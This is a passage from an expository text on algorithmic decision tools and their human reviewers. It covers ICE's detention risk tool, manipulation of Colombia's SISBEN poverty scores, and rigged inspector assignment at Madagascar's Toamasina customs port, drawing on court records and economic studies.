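Still, the edits are a further reason to distrust the acceptance rate. The rate can rise because reviewers come to agree with the algorithm, or because the agency changes the algorithm to suit the reviewers. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2015), the internal watchdog of the Department of Homeland Security, called the tool time-consuming and "not effective in determining which aliens to release".

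### The end of bond and release recommendations

Records from ICE's New York office show the effects of the two removals. Hausman (2020), in *Declaration of David Hausman*, analysed 20,433 of the office's decisions for a lawsuit against the agency. The tool recommended bond in 21% of cases up to 13 February 2015 and in none after that date. The office set bond 559 times in 2014, 45 times in 2015 and once in 2016. The share of people it detained without bond rose from 60% in 2014 to 92% in 2015.

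The new software was probably not the only cause. The tool had never recommended bond for people it rated low on both risks. Officials set bond for 59 of them anyway in 2013 and 2014, but for only one in 2015 and 2016. Removing the bond option did not change the recommendations for this group, so officials had probably also been told, or had understood, that the office no longer wanted bonds.

The tool last recommended release on 5 June 2017. The same update seems to have made it harder to get a low flight-risk rating. Lawyers for detainees compared the old and new scoring rules in a court filing, *Petitioners’ Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce* (Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues, 2020). Under the old rules, people who had entered the country unlawfully received 14 points if they came after 2014 and none if they came earlier. The new rules appeared to give all of them 14 points.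 Ten points meant high risk, so the change alone could move a person who had crossed the border twenty years before from no points to a high rating.

The department gave a political reason for removing release as a recommendation. It said it wanted to "better align" ICE's processes with an executive order on border security (Defense One, 2018). ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* notes that the order called for an end to "catch and release", the practice of freeing people while their cases continued. An email to ICE offices, which Belsher and colleagues quote, said that all recommendations would now be "compliant" with the president's orders. A memo from February 2017 had already told officers to grant release "sparingly".

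### What officers did with the new recommendation

The sudden update created a natural experiment. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared ICE's decisions before and after 5 June 2017 using regression discontinuity in time, a method for detecting a jump in outcomes on a particular date. If the people ICE arrested in early June resembled those it arrested in late May, the update is the most likely cause of any jump. The president's orders and the memo on release were already months old, so they could not by themselves explain a sudden change in June.

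Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Before the update, officers rejected well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. Afterwards, they rejected detention recommendations only slightly more often, even though the tool now recommended detention for many more people.

Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's recommendation. This second level of review made it harder for people to be released against the new recommendations, when it should have given those wrongly detained another chance.

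When officers defer to the tool, editing its recommendations can in effect change detention policy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officers release 40 of every 100 people for whom the tool recommends release, but only one of every 100 for whom it recommends detention. Managers then switch the recommendation for a group of 100 people from release to detention. If officers respond to each type of recommendation as before, releases in that group fall from 40 to one, and the share of recommendations that officers accept rises from 40% to 99%.

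The actual fall in releases was smaller, partly because many people had been released without a release recommendation. In New York before the update, the tool recommended release in about 5% of cases, but 16% ended in release.

Hausman could not separate the effect of removing the release recommendation from the effect of the harsher flight-risk points. ICE also emailed officers about the update on 6 June, the day after the last release recommendation. Officers received the new software and a message about what their leaders wanted at almost the same time, so comparing dates cannot show which of the two changed their decisions.

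### Automation bias or obedience?

Some of this looks like automation bias. The tool still calculated risk levels, so an officer could see a low risk rating alongside a recommendation to detain, and follow the recommendation. Recommendations can also influence people who do not answer to the agency responsible for them, as Albright found with bail judges.

ICE officers followed the computer almost only when it recommended detention. People who trust a computer too much would be expected to follow its recommendations to release as well. The pattern fits selective adherence better, because officers already tended to favour detention.

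The New York records contain stronger evidence against automation bias because they show what happened to people the tool rated low risk for both danger and flight.

| Year | Low-risk people | Tool recommended release | Tool left it to a supervisor | Detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 56 | 0 | 44% |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 1 | 35% |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 1 | 76% |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 0 | 58% |
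| 2017 | 244 | 148 | 72 | 85% |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 144 | 97% |
| 2019 (to September) | 70 | 0 | 62 | 96% |

In 2018 and 2019 the tool made no recommendation for 206 of these 233 people and left the decision to a supervisor. The office released seven of the 233 and set bond for one, so supervisors must have detained at least 198 of the 206 without a recommendation to follow.

The New York office had also started rejecting recommendations to release people before the software changed. In 2017 the tool recommended release for 148 low-risk people, all by 5 June, but in the whole year the office released only 33 people and set bond for three. Officials therefore rejected at least three-quarters of those recommendations. Koulish and Evans date the start of this disagreement to February 2017, just after Trump took office, and conclude that it led to the June update. The timing is consistent with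 their conclusion, but Trump's January orders could have caused both the disagreement and the update.

These figures weaken the claim in Hausman's declaration that the tool's new recommendations "precipitated" the change in New York's decisions. The June jump he later found in ICE's decisions could still be real, since New York may have become strict before other offices did.

Obedience to superiors and the officers' own preference for detention explain more of this evidence than automation bias does. An email had made clear what the agency's leaders wanted, and an officer who wanted to release someone had to justify it in writing to a supervisor who would probably refuse. Hausman also suggests that officers' lack of independence may explain why they almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. Proving this would require offices that received only the email or only the new software,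 but ICE introduced both together.

The right fix depends on the cause. Training officers to question a computer might reduce automation bias, but it would have little effect on officers who understand the recommendation and treat it as an order.

### Policy or manipulation?

ICE could reply that it only carried out the policy of an elected president. Every risk tool contains policy choices, such as the thresholds in VioGén. The law also gives ICE wide discretion to detain.

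Moving a threshold is different from deleting an outcome, though. If Mara's city raised its threshold from 60 points to 70, a poorer tenant could still qualify. After June 2017, no fact about a person could lead ICE's tool to recommend release, yet it still produced risk ratings. Evans and Koulish conclude that the tool put a "veneer of risk" on punishment. Their judgment also covers the earlier edits, which are easier to defend because officials may honestly disagree about how dangerous an offence is.

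Secrecy is the clearer fault, because a public order to detain nearly everyone would have had a similar effect, but lawyers could have challenged it at once. The public learned of the software change from journalists a year later. Hausman suggests that agencies announce changes to an algorithm as openly as any other policy change.

### The New York lawsuit

People in detention could not have discovered the change from their own cases. According to The Intercept, ICE gave them a form that said it had decided to detain them but did not include their risk levels or the tool's recommendation. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) had to sue ICE for the data. In February 2020 the NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, brought a class action accusing ICE's New York office of a "no-release policy".

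ICE denied that any such policy existed. According to Judge Hellerstein's opinion in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, ICE said in its defence that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with a conviction or pending criminal charges, and that people it released were increasingly failing to attend their hearings.

That might explain a high rate of detention overall, but not the drop in releases among people ICE's own tool rated as low risk. The share of them who were released or offered bond fell from 47% before the update to under 4% afterwards. If the new scoring made low ratings harder to get, the people who still received one should have been safer to release than before.

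The lawsuit also claimed that immigration judges later granted bond to about 40% of the people ICE detained. This suggests that many did not need to be detained, although a judge may hear evidence that the officer never had. The judges are also not fully independent, because they work for the Department of Justice, which is part of the executive branch (Villagran, 2026, *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants*).

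In March 2020 Judge Alvin Hellerstein ordered the office to stop using any practice stricter than those in place before 6 June 2017. The office responded by adding a worksheet on which officers recorded their reasons. In November an ICE official testified that the office had made no other change to its practices, still used the altered tool and had assigned nobody to review completed worksheets. Belsher and colleagues also found factual errors in the completed worksheets.

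The two sides settled in 2022. ICE agreed to consider release in every case the settlement covered, document its reasons, train its officers and send regular reports to the plaintiffs' lawyers. It continued to deny ever having a no-release policy, according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022).

The settlement barely changed the results. City Limits, a New York news site, reported that from March 2022 to February 2025 the office released people in 0.8% of cases and set bond in 0.4%. In August 2025 Hellerstein ordered ICE to comply and to work out a plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers. The order also extends monitoring by one day for every day ICE fails to comply, according to the Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

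Most of the months those figures cover fell under President Biden, so obedience to Trump's 2017 orders cannot fully explain them. Local managers may have kept the policy going, or detention may have become the office's habit.

### What ICE uses in 2026

In June 2024 the department's Inspector General found that ICE still used the tool, but inconsistently. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* reports that officers had not run it for 33% of the people in detention, and that nine of 25 field offices had completed less than three-quarters of the required assessments. The Inspector General worried mainly that ICE might release dangerous people, although it had released only 3% of those the tool recommended detaining. The agency promised formal guidance by the end of November 2024, nearly twelve years after it introduced the tool nationally.

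It is unclear whether officers still use the tool in 2026, but under a newer policy it could affect few decisions. Since July 2025 ICE has claimed that the law requires it to detain, without a bond hearing, anyone who entered the country illegally, even years ago. Under that reading, officers have no discretion over these people, so a risk score cannot change the result. Officers still decide whether to detain people who entered legally and overstayed a visa, because the policy does not cover them.

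By September 2026, according to Villagran, nine of the 11 federal appeals courts that had ruled on the policy had rejected ICE's interpretation. The Migration Policy Institute reported in October, in *ICE's Fast-Growing Detention Network Faces Scrutiny amid Record Deaths and Alleged Waste*, that the Supreme Court had agreed to review the policy. ICE was holding an average of 66,000 people a day in July 2026. If the Court rejects the policy, officers will have to decide many more of these cases individually, and a tool that cannot recommend release would matter again.

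## Colombia's poverty score: officials who changed the answers

ICE could change its algorithm's recommendations because it controlled the software. In Colombia, the national government, not town halls, set the formula that scored a family's poverty and the score needed for subsidised health insurance. But municipal staff collected the answers and typed them in, and after they learned the formula in 1997, unusually many families scored just low enough to qualify.

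### How a family got its score

SISBEN is short for the Spanish for "System of Beneficiary Selection". Its first version ran from 1994 to 2003. Municipal interviewers went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods, and families elsewhere could request an interview. Local staff entered the answers into software from the national government, which used a points table, not a machine-learning model, to calculate a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with 47 or less could get the health subsidy, and from 2002 the score also decided access to many other programmes. An official who wanted to change a family's eligibility had to change the answers or the score itself.

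Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analysed the records of about 18 million people in towns and cities. The family below is invented, but the points come from the real table, reproduced in the paper's appendix.

| Part of the score | The family's answers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Education and work | Main earner left secondary school early and is self-employed without social security; members over 11 average four and a half years of schooling | 8.0 |
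| Housing | Brick walls, zinc roof without a ceiling, cement floor, four basic appliances but no washing machine | 18.3 |
| Household | Five people, including two children and two workers, in three rooms; income per head is a fifth of the minimum wage | 4.3 |
| Utilities | Piped water, toilet connected to the sewer, rubbish collection | 17.4 |
| Total | | 48.0 |

This family misses the subsidy by one point. If a clerk records the cement floor as dirt, the score falls by 3.7 points to 44.3 and the family qualifies. A clerk who doesn't know how many points each answer carries might instead record that one of the two workers has no job, while leaving the family's income unchanged. That lowers the score by only 0.7 points to 47.3, which is still too high to qualify.

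### Interviews before elections

In the early years, many people believed that an interview was enough to get benefits, so a mayor could win favour just by sending interviewers. Interviews increased around mayoral elections, most clearly before the 1997 vote. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt, since municipalities were supposed to interview poor families. Mayors could not run for immediate re-election, but they could help their party's candidate and stand for other posts later.

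Not every municipality had a surge in interviews before elections. In the election years 1997, 2000 and 2003, the average municipality carried out 51% of the year's interviews in the six months before the vote, about what an even spread would give. After 1998 there were no obvious surges.

By then, people had gradually learned that they needed a low score, not just an interview. And some time after July 1997, the National Planning Department had explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation, which it also distributed as a pamphlet.

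### Testing for a jump at the cutoff

If nobody cheats, a town should have about as many families just below a score of 47 as just above it, because families who score 46.9 and 47.1 live in much the same way. The table shows part of an invented town of 10,000 families, first with honest answers and then after officials lower the scores of 120 families.

| Score | Families, honest answers | Families, 120 scores lowered |
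|---|---|---|
| 44 to 45 | 300 | 320 |
| 45 to 46 | 300 | 340 |
| 46 to 47 (last band that qualifies) | 300 | 360 |
| 47 to 48 | 300 | 230 |
| 48 to 49 | 300 | 260 |
| 49 to 50 | 300 | 290 |

To measure the jump, a researcher draws one line through the three bands below the cutoff and another through the three above it, then extends both to 47. With honest answers, both lines reach 300, so there is no jump. After the cheating, the lower line rises by 20 families per point and reaches 370 at the cutoff, while the upper line comes down to 215. The jump is 155 families, or 1.55% of the town.

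Camacho and Conover used a more refined version of this method on each year's interviews. From 1994 to 1997 the jump was between 0.02 and 0.08 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. It rose to 0.87 in 1998, peaked at 1.68 in 2001 and was still 1.55 in 2003, the same as in the invented town.

The test cannot identify which families have false scores, and it can miss crude cheating, because an official who lowers a score from 60 to 31 does not increase the number of scores just below 47. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but their files had the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and listed the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk.

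### False answers, correct arithmetic

Camacho and Conover searched for more cases of this kind by looking for families in the same municipality and month whose points matched in all four parts of the table. They flagged the places and months where such matches were most common, which covered about 415,000 people. Of these, 97% scored below the cutoff, compared with about 50% in a 1993 national household survey. Officials had recorded 91% of the flagged people after 1997.

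Some of these matches may be innocent, because poor families in similar houses can give similar answers and would tend to have low scores anyway. But many of the flagged scores were between 35 and 47. If poverty alone explained the matches, more of them should have been near the bottom of the scale.

The researchers also recalculated every score from the recorded answers, and the jump at 47 remained. If officials had only typed in a lower final score, the recalculated scores would have been higher than the recorded ones and the jump would have disappeared, so most of the false information must have been in the answers. The recalculated housing and utilities points matched the recorded ones for more than 99% of households. The household part matched for only 89%, mostly because municipalities had entered the wrong minimum wage, by accident or on purpose.

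A few places did overwrite scores. Four municipalities recorded whole-number scores that the formula could not produce, and eight municipalities accounted for most of the 14,354 families with an impossible score of zero. An auditor who reran the program would have caught these scores, but would have missed a cement floor recorded as dirt, because the score matched the false answer in the file, as it did with the false income in Mara's rent claim. Finding that error would have required visiting the house or comparing the file with thousands of others.

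### Ruling out other causes

The formula itself probably doesn't explain why more scores fell just below 47 than just above it. Camacho and Conover counted how many of its roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers produce each score and found no jump at the cutoff.

Colombia's 1999 recession made many families poorer, but it does not seem to have caused the jump, because its effect should have appeared in other data too. The researchers applied the SISBEN formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody could win a subsidy by looking poor, and found no jump. By 2003 people in the survey were slightly better off, while SISBEN scores had moved in the opposite direction.

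It also seems unlikely that municipalities had simply become better at finding poor families, since that would have lowered scores generally without creating a sharp drop at exactly 47. The municipalities conducting interviews did not become significantly poorer over time, and the number of interviews in richer and poorer neighbourhoods stayed fairly steady apart from the election surges. In one municipality with a sharp jump after 1998, the blocks that interviewers visited later had been no poorer in the 1993 census than those they visited earlier.

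These checks leave little doubt that scores were manipulated, but more doubt about who did it. Households can lie, and interviewers can sell answers or help a neighbour. The 45,000 identical scores suggest that someone higher up was involved, because they would have been hard for a supervisor to miss. The timing also suggests that the people responsible had seen the pamphlet. It is less clear how much of the change the pamphlet caused, because at about the same time families were learning that a low score was worth having.

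### Close elections and local watchdogs

If officials lowered scores to win votes, they should have done it most where elections were close. Camacho and Conover compared the same municipalities over three elections and measured how many more interviews scored just below the cutoff than just above it in the six months before each vote. This excess was 0.18 standard deviations larger when the previous mayoral race had been about 18 percentage points closer (a standard deviation measures how much the municipalities typically varied). The difference is modest and based on only 132 observations.

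As a check, they repeated the comparison for periods when no election was near. They found no sign of the link in the preceding six months. A year before the election, the estimate was 0.07, which could be due to chance but is not clearly smaller than 0.18.

The evidence on local monitoring is weaker. In Camacho and Conover's final estimates, municipalities with more community organisations or higher newspaper circulation had slightly smaller jumps, by 0.03 to 0.07 standard deviations. But these municipalities may also differ from others in other ways, and the newspaper data come from 2004, after the first SISBEN had ended. The summary of their 2011 article includes the finding on elections but not the one on monitoring.

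Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that about three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. Few of these people were rich. In the 1993 survey, people with a score of 47 lived on about US$49 per person a month, compared with US$36 for those below 25. A mayor could argue that the cutoff was arbitrary and that a family at 48 needed a doctor too, much as caseworkers in the American Midwest defended inflating children's scores. But the money was limited, so a family with political connections could take the place of a poorer family without them.

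### Should the formula be secret?

A published formula lets people challenge a decision. The family with 48 points could check each answer, see that it had missed the subsidy because of a wrong entry for its roof, and ask for a correction. But a dishonest clerk could use the same table to work out which entry to falsify. Colombia had given the formula to the officials in charge of the data, who could most easily misuse it.

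The second SISBEN, which began in 2003, used a new questionnaire and a secret formula. The government also restricted interviews and the award of benefits before elections in some municipalities. Secrecy did not end the cheating, as Camacho and Conover mention later work by Bottia, Cardona and Medina that found individuals manipulating this version too. Secrecy also depends on the software, because local staff who can enter answers and see the score at once can learn the formula by trial and error, as some Allegheny screeners tried to do by rerunning their tool.

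An experiment in Indonesia suggests that high stakes alone may not distort answers much while the formula is secret. For *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (2020), Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues worked with the government on its 2015 census of 25 million mostly poorer households, which determined who would receive aid. In randomly chosen provinces, census takers asked whether the household owned a flat-screen television. Elsewhere they asked about the number of rooms. Questions on SIM cards and toilets also varied in this way.

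Six months later, a separate national survey asked everyone about televisions. Households in provinces where the census had included the television question were 15% less likely to report owning one. A year after that, the difference had gone. The other three questions never had a detectable effect. Shops in those provinces sold no fewer televisions, so people had briefly hidden their sets from interviewers rather than stopped buying them.

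This is reassuring about households, but less so about officials. Families knew the questions but not how many points each answer carried, and the researchers measured answers in a later survey rather than lies in the census. The experiment also did not test what local staff would do if they had the formula and an election to win. Banerjee and colleagues describe Colombia's disclosure as unusual, because governments almost always keep such formulas secret.

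In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested disclosure more directly in Kenya. They offered smartphone users up to 1,000 shillings a week if an app guessed from their phone use that they were, for example, high earners. They showed the formula to some participants but not others. Disclosure reduced the performance of a standard formula by 23% and that of a formula designed to withstand gaming by 9.3%.

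The second formula worked better because it took account of how easily people could fake each behaviour. Sending extra texts is easy, while receiving more calls is harder because other people have to make them, as the cost estimates in the 2026 appendix by Björkegren and colleagues confirm. A poverty score could similarly give less weight to a television, which a family can hide, than to the walls of its house. But this protects only against cheating by the family. A clerk can change "brick" to "cardboard" as easily as any other answer, so no choice of weights would have stopped the cheating in Colombia's town halls.

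### From answers to records

Later reforms tried to check the answers against other information. According to Función Pública, the Colombian government's civil-service department, decrees from 2008 and 2010 set rules for suspending or removing records and dates for municipalities to send in their raw databases. National staff with raw data from every town can look for repeated answers or a jump at a cutoff, which a clerk who sees one file at a time cannot do.

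*Las 10 cifras del Sisbén* (2016) reports that the planning department's checks identified 384,000 inconsistent cases in August 2016, including people who had died and people with high incomes. These cases were not necessarily fraud, because 74% of the database had not been updated since 2011 and a family's circumstances can change a lot in five years. For the same reason, comparing the figure with the earlier estimate of three million changed scores would not show whether cheating had fallen. In December 2016 the government approved a fourth version of Sisbén with a new way of calculating the score. The planning department announced it in a press release, *Aprobada reforma al Sisbén para hacer justicia social* (2016), and promised in the full title to punish cheats.

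In 2026 Colombia began to replace SISBEN with the Universal Income Registry (RUI), which combines data from 47 public bodies (Trujillo Velásquez, 2026, *Hoy empezó en Bogotá la transición del Sisbén al Registro Universal*). Bogotá started the transition on 1 July, but the national government postponed the change to 1 August (Pulzo, 2026, *Atención beneficiarios del Sisbén*). An online service for accessing the registry opened that day (El Universal, 2026, *Sisbén evoluciona al RUI*). The registry will also take account of money that people receive through payment apps such as Nequi (Sanchez, 2026, *¿Recibe dinero por Nequi?*).

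A local clerk should find it much harder to falsify 47 sets of records than one questionnaire. But as Banerjee and colleagues explain, many people in poorer countries work informally and have no reliable record of their income. That problem led governments to ask about floors and televisions, and the registry brings it back. A street trader paid in cash may look poorer in the registry than one paid through an app. Someone who collects money on an app for a relative may look richer than they are, and to correct the error they would need to know which record caused it.

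## Madagascar's customs: corruption in who reviews which case

Checking answers against other records, as Colombia's new registry does, makes false data harder to enter, but it doesn't help if a dishonest applicant can choose which official reviews the file. At Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, software was supposed to prevent this by assigning import declarations to customs inspectors more or less at random. Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues found in *Corruption in Customs* (2021) that for about 10% of declarations, the broker and inspector were paired more often than chance could explain. These inspectors also treated the declarations leniently.

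Customs collects 48% of Madagascar's tax revenue, most of it at the port of Toamasina. About 16 inspectors work there, and each oversees roughly $17 million in taxes a year.

### From declaration to clearance

An importer usually hires a customs broker, a licensed agent who files the declaration and pays the duties. The broker registers the declaration in ASYCUDA, United Nations software that more than 100 customs agencies use.

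An outside contractor called GasyNet then uses its proprietary model to give the declaration a risk score from 1 to 9, and recommends a type of check. The inspector reads the documents in the "yellow channel" and examines the cargo in the "red channel". For a few high-risk declarations with a doubtful price, GasyNet also sends a valuation advice, a detailed estimate of what the goods are worth.

At the same time, ASYCUDA assigns the declaration to whichever logged-in inspector has the fewest declarations waiting. This is a simple automated rule, not machine learning. Fast inspectors receive more declarations than slow ones, but a broker should not be able to predict who will get a particular one. The port manager can reassign a declaration, for instance when an inspector is ill, and did so in 6% of cases.

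The inspector, who is the human reviewer, can switch the declaration to the other channel, raise the declared value or weight, reclassify the goods, record a fraud and impose a penalty. The inspector can also accept the declaration as it is and clear the goods. The most common customs fraud in Madagascar is understating the value of a shipment, so a broker who does this benefits from an inspector who will ignore the computer's warnings.

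### Counting how often a broker meets an inspector

An invented case at the port's averages shows how the researchers looked for manipulation. Suppose a broker files 173 declarations in six months and all 16 inspectors work at the same speed. Each inspector should receive about 173 ÷ 16 = 10.8 of them. If only chance is at work, the standard deviation is

√(173 × 1/16 × 15/16) ≈ 3.2

Most inspectors would therefore handle between 4 and 17 of the broker's declarations. If one inspector handled 40, that would be about 9 standard deviations above the average ((40 − 10.8) ÷ 3.2), which would almost never happen under random assignment.

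Inspectors work at different speeds, so Chalendard and colleagues used each one's share of all the port's declarations as a benchmark. An inspector who clears 9% of the port's declarations should clear about 9% of every broker's. They simulated honest assignment thousands of times and flagged an inspector-broker pair only if the inspector had handled more of the broker's declarations than in at least 99% of the simulations. They repeated this with different estimates of the inspectors' speeds and kept the flag only if the result almost always held.

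The port had about 690 possible inspector-broker pairs in each half-year. A test this strict would flag at most about seven by chance, but the researchers flagged an average of 23. Between January 2015 and November 2017, flagged pairs accounted for 4,661 of 45,058 declarations, or 10.3%. In a typical half-year, the flagged pairs involved ten of the 16 inspectors and 14 of the 45 brokers.

The 10% is only an approximate count of manipulated declarations. In the invented case, the test counts all 40 meetings between the broker and inspector, although about 11 would have happened anyway. It also misses bribes that a broker pays after an honest draw, and it would find nothing if every inspector took bribes on the same terms.

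Unusual pairs can have innocent causes, since a broker who files mostly on Tuesdays will keep meeting inspectors who work on Tuesdays. A second version of the test allowed for the day of the week and gave almost the same result, 10.1%. The researchers also tested declarations for which a broker had little reason to choose an inspector. They flagged none of the declarations for goods that owed no tax, and only 1% of those from trusted importers whose goods were not inspected. A general fault in the software would probably have affected these declarations too.

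Most of the unusual pairs came from the computer's first assignment, which suggests that staff with access to the system were involved. The port manager's reassignments strengthened the pattern. An outside auditor noticed that someone was using the system's administrator account several times a day, although agencies normally need it only a few times a year. The auditor also saw long queues outside the office of the head of IT, who does not normally deal with clients. One inspector complained to the researchers, "I never get the good declarations." When the researchers showed the port manager their first results, he acknowledged that manipulation was common.

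### Riskier goods and lighter checks

Meeting unusually often doesn't prove that a broker and an inspector are corrupt, so Chalendard and colleagues also looked at what the brokers were importing. The more a pair's meetings exceeded the expected number, the higher the risk scores and tax rates on its declarations, and the lower the declared prices relative to the usual price of the same goods. The potential tax was more than $20,000 on half of the flagged declarations and on a quarter of the others.

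These inspectors checked such declarations less carefully, whereas an honest inspector would check them more carefully. The researchers compared declarations with similar goods, tax rates and risk scores, and allowed for how each inspector and each broker usually performed. They estimated that the inspector in the invented pair would clear the broker's declarations about 29% faster than otherwise and record fraud about 4.6 percentage points less often. That is a large difference, because inspectors recorded fraud in only 8% of all declarations.

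The comparison makes it unlikely that IT staff were just sending risky goods to the least competent inspectors, because an incompetent inspector would miss fraud by every broker. Allowing for the number of previous dealings between inspector and broker barely changed the results, so the pattern probably doesn't come from inspectors relaxing with brokers they know well. Familiarity also would not explain why the goods were riskier in the first place. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for inspectors' workloads and left out declarations filed at night or at weekends.

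The researchers inferred the bribes from these patterns and did not observe any payments. They think brokers paid IT staff or the port manager to get the inspector they wanted, then shared the tax savings with that inspector. The data do not show who proposed the arrangement or how the participants divided the money. Nearly a third of inspectors in a national survey said traders regularly threatened them, so some may have cooperated partly out of fear.

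### Lost revenue and impressive performance figures

To estimate the lost tax revenue, the researchers valued the goods using the prices that exporting countries had reported for similar goods. Flagged declarations brought in an average of $11,423 in tax and would have brought in another $2,962, or 26% more, without the scheme. Because these declarations made up about a tenth of the total, the port's overall revenue would have been about 3% higher. The published version, *Corruption in Customs* (2023), gives the same estimate for overall revenue.

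Both figures are rough, because nobody knows the true value of every shipment. They also leave out evasion that brokers arranged with inspectors outside this scheme.

In a typical half-year, two inspectors accounted for 55% of the losses. Inspectors who had worked at the port longer tended to handle more flagged declarations. Among 20 inspectors who answered the survey, those with more flagged declarations were more satisfied with their jobs and more likely to say they knew which firms cheated most.

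The port's ordinary performance figures would not have exposed these inspectors. Flagged declarations brought in more tax than the average declaration ($11,423 compared with $10,446) because they covered larger and more heavily taxed shipments. An inspector who took the most valuable declarations and charged too little tax on them could still collect more per declaration than an honest colleague. The port also paid bonuses for speed, revenue and fraud detection, and the scheme could improve an inspector's results for speed and revenue.

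### An outside body runs the draw

After the researchers presented their early findings, the head of customs punished some inspectors, pushed others to retire and suspended the head of IT. On 18 November 2017 he also put GasyNet in charge of assigning declarations, which it did at random with its own software. The unusual pairs almost disappeared, and tax per declaration rose in the first few months.

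About four months later, the unusual pairs returned. Customs IT staff had found a way to keep some declarations from reaching GasyNet, so the old system could still assign them. During the first year, they withheld 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, or 7.2%.

Not all of these were corrupt, because the method also caught declarations that other brokers happened to file at the same time. Only 36% of the withheld declarations went to unusual pairs. But brokers' withheld declarations tended to go to the inspectors they had met unusually often before the reform, and inspectors were lenient mainly with these brokers.

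The declarations that GasyNet did assign provide a check on the pairing test. Almost none of them came from inspectors and brokers who were paired unusually often, and the few that did, by chance, had no link with risky goods, faster clearance or fewer fraud findings. If friendship or habit had caused the original pattern, inspectors should have kept favouring the same brokers when they were paired at random, although there would have been fewer such cases to study.

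The reform was not a controlled experiment, so its early success may not be due entirely to GasyNet's software. The punishments came at around the same time as the new draw and may have frightened people into stopping for a while.

Chalendard and colleagues estimate that the scheme cost 2.6% of revenue in the year after the reform, barely less than the 3% before it, though the two calculations differ slightly. The number of declarations involved fell much further, from about 1,600 a year handled by flagged pairs to about 460 withheld declarations that went to unusual pairs. But the scheme cost an estimated average of $11,223 on each of the 460, more than the tax actually paid.

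GasyNet was independent of the inspectors, but it depended on customs for the list of declarations to assign. It identified declarations missing from that list by comparing its own daily list with the list of declarations customs had cleared. Customs eventually ended the manipulation with better IT infrastructure. An outside body that runs a draw needs its own way to count the cases. At Toamasina, for instance, a separate company manages the container terminal and weighs arriving containers, so its records could help show whether a declaration was missing.

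Other institutions could use the pairing test. Chalendard and colleagues note that 162 countries assign court cases to judges at random to deter corruption. A random draw prevents a litigant from agreeing a bribe with a chosen judge in advance, although the judge could still take one after the draw. Auditors can also compare the actual assignments with the pattern a random draw would produce.

### When does a bribe pay?

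A simple condition helps to explain why well-paid inspectors might take bribes. An official who cares only about money gains from a corrupt decision if

gain > chance of detection × penalty

The gain is the bribe minus what the official would have earned by doing the job honestly. The chance of detection here means the chance that someone discovers and punishes the bribe. The penalty includes the value of the job the official could lose.

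On paper, Toamasina's inspectors had strong reasons to be honest. They earned about $11,000 a year, 21 times the country's average income per person, and received 5 to 20% of the fines they imposed. Suppose an inspector could earn a $200 bonus by reporting a fraud, but a broker offers $700 to ignore it, so taking the bribe would bring in an extra $500. If getting caught would cost the inspector five years' pay, or $55,000, a 1% chance of detection makes the expected loss $550 and the inspector refuses, but a 0.1% chance makes it only $55 and the inspector accepts.

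The survey suggests that the chance of punishment was low, since only 6% of inspectors said that customs punished unethical conduct. High pay means people lose more if they are fired, but it does little to deter those who don't expect to be fired.

The condition describes when a bribe is tempting, but many officials refuse even when they would profit. In a typical half-year, six of the 16 inspectors had no flagged pairs. An official may also cooperate out of fear of a violent trader, even when the bribe alone would not be worth the risk.

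A broker will not pay more in bribes than it saves in tax, so a scheme that needs both an inspector and IT staff works only if the saving covers what each of them wants. The outside draw made the scheme harder and probably riskier, which should have ended the less profitable deals first. That fits what happened after the reform, when the scheme involved fewer declarations but cost the government far more tax on each. Another possible explanation is that IT staff had time to help only their best clients.

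### Does review open a new channel or move an old one?

The same condition applies when an agency adds a human reviewer. Suppose a clerk in Mara's city would enter a false income for a bribe, much as officials falsified answers for Colombia's poverty score. The clerk has a 10% chance of being caught and would then lose €10,000, so the bribe must be worth more than €1,000. The city then adds reviewers who can approve claims that the algorithm would refuse. Nobody checks their overrides, so a reviewer has only a 5% chance of being caught and, with the same penalty, will accept any bribe above €500.

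| Value of a false approval to the claimant | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| €300 | No bribe | No bribe |
| €800 | No bribe | The claimant bribes the reviewer |
| €2,000 | The claimant bribes the clerk | The claimant bribes the reviewer |

Review creates an opportunity for bribery on the €800 claim, which was too small to tempt the clerk. For the €2,000 claim, it only changes which official takes the bribe. A city that counted corrupt overrides would find both and might blame review for both, although the €2,000 claimant would have cheated anyway.

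If the city starts checking overrides and raises a reviewer's chance of detection to 30%, a reviewer will want a bribe of more than €3,000. The €2,000 claimant then goes back to bribing the clerk, and the €800 claimant gives up. The checks have stopped claimants from bribing reviewers, but to stop them from bribing clerks the city must also make it riskier to enter a false income.

The reviewer's powers also matter. A reviewer who can only stop payments cannot sell an approval that the algorithm has refused. The claimant must still bribe the clerk, and perhaps also pay the reviewer to overlook the false income, so this kind of review makes cheating more expensive. But the reviewer could also extort honest claimants by threatening to stop their payments. Those claimants have a reason to complain, whereas a broker who saves tax and an inspector who takes a share of the savings both benefit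 from keeping quiet. Chalendard and colleagues cite this shared benefit to explain why the corruption at Toamasina was so hard to remove.

Abolishing review would not have solved the problem at Toamasina, because brokers could then have understated declared values without paying an inspector. The port needed inspectors whom brokers could not choose.

### Corrupt uses of AI

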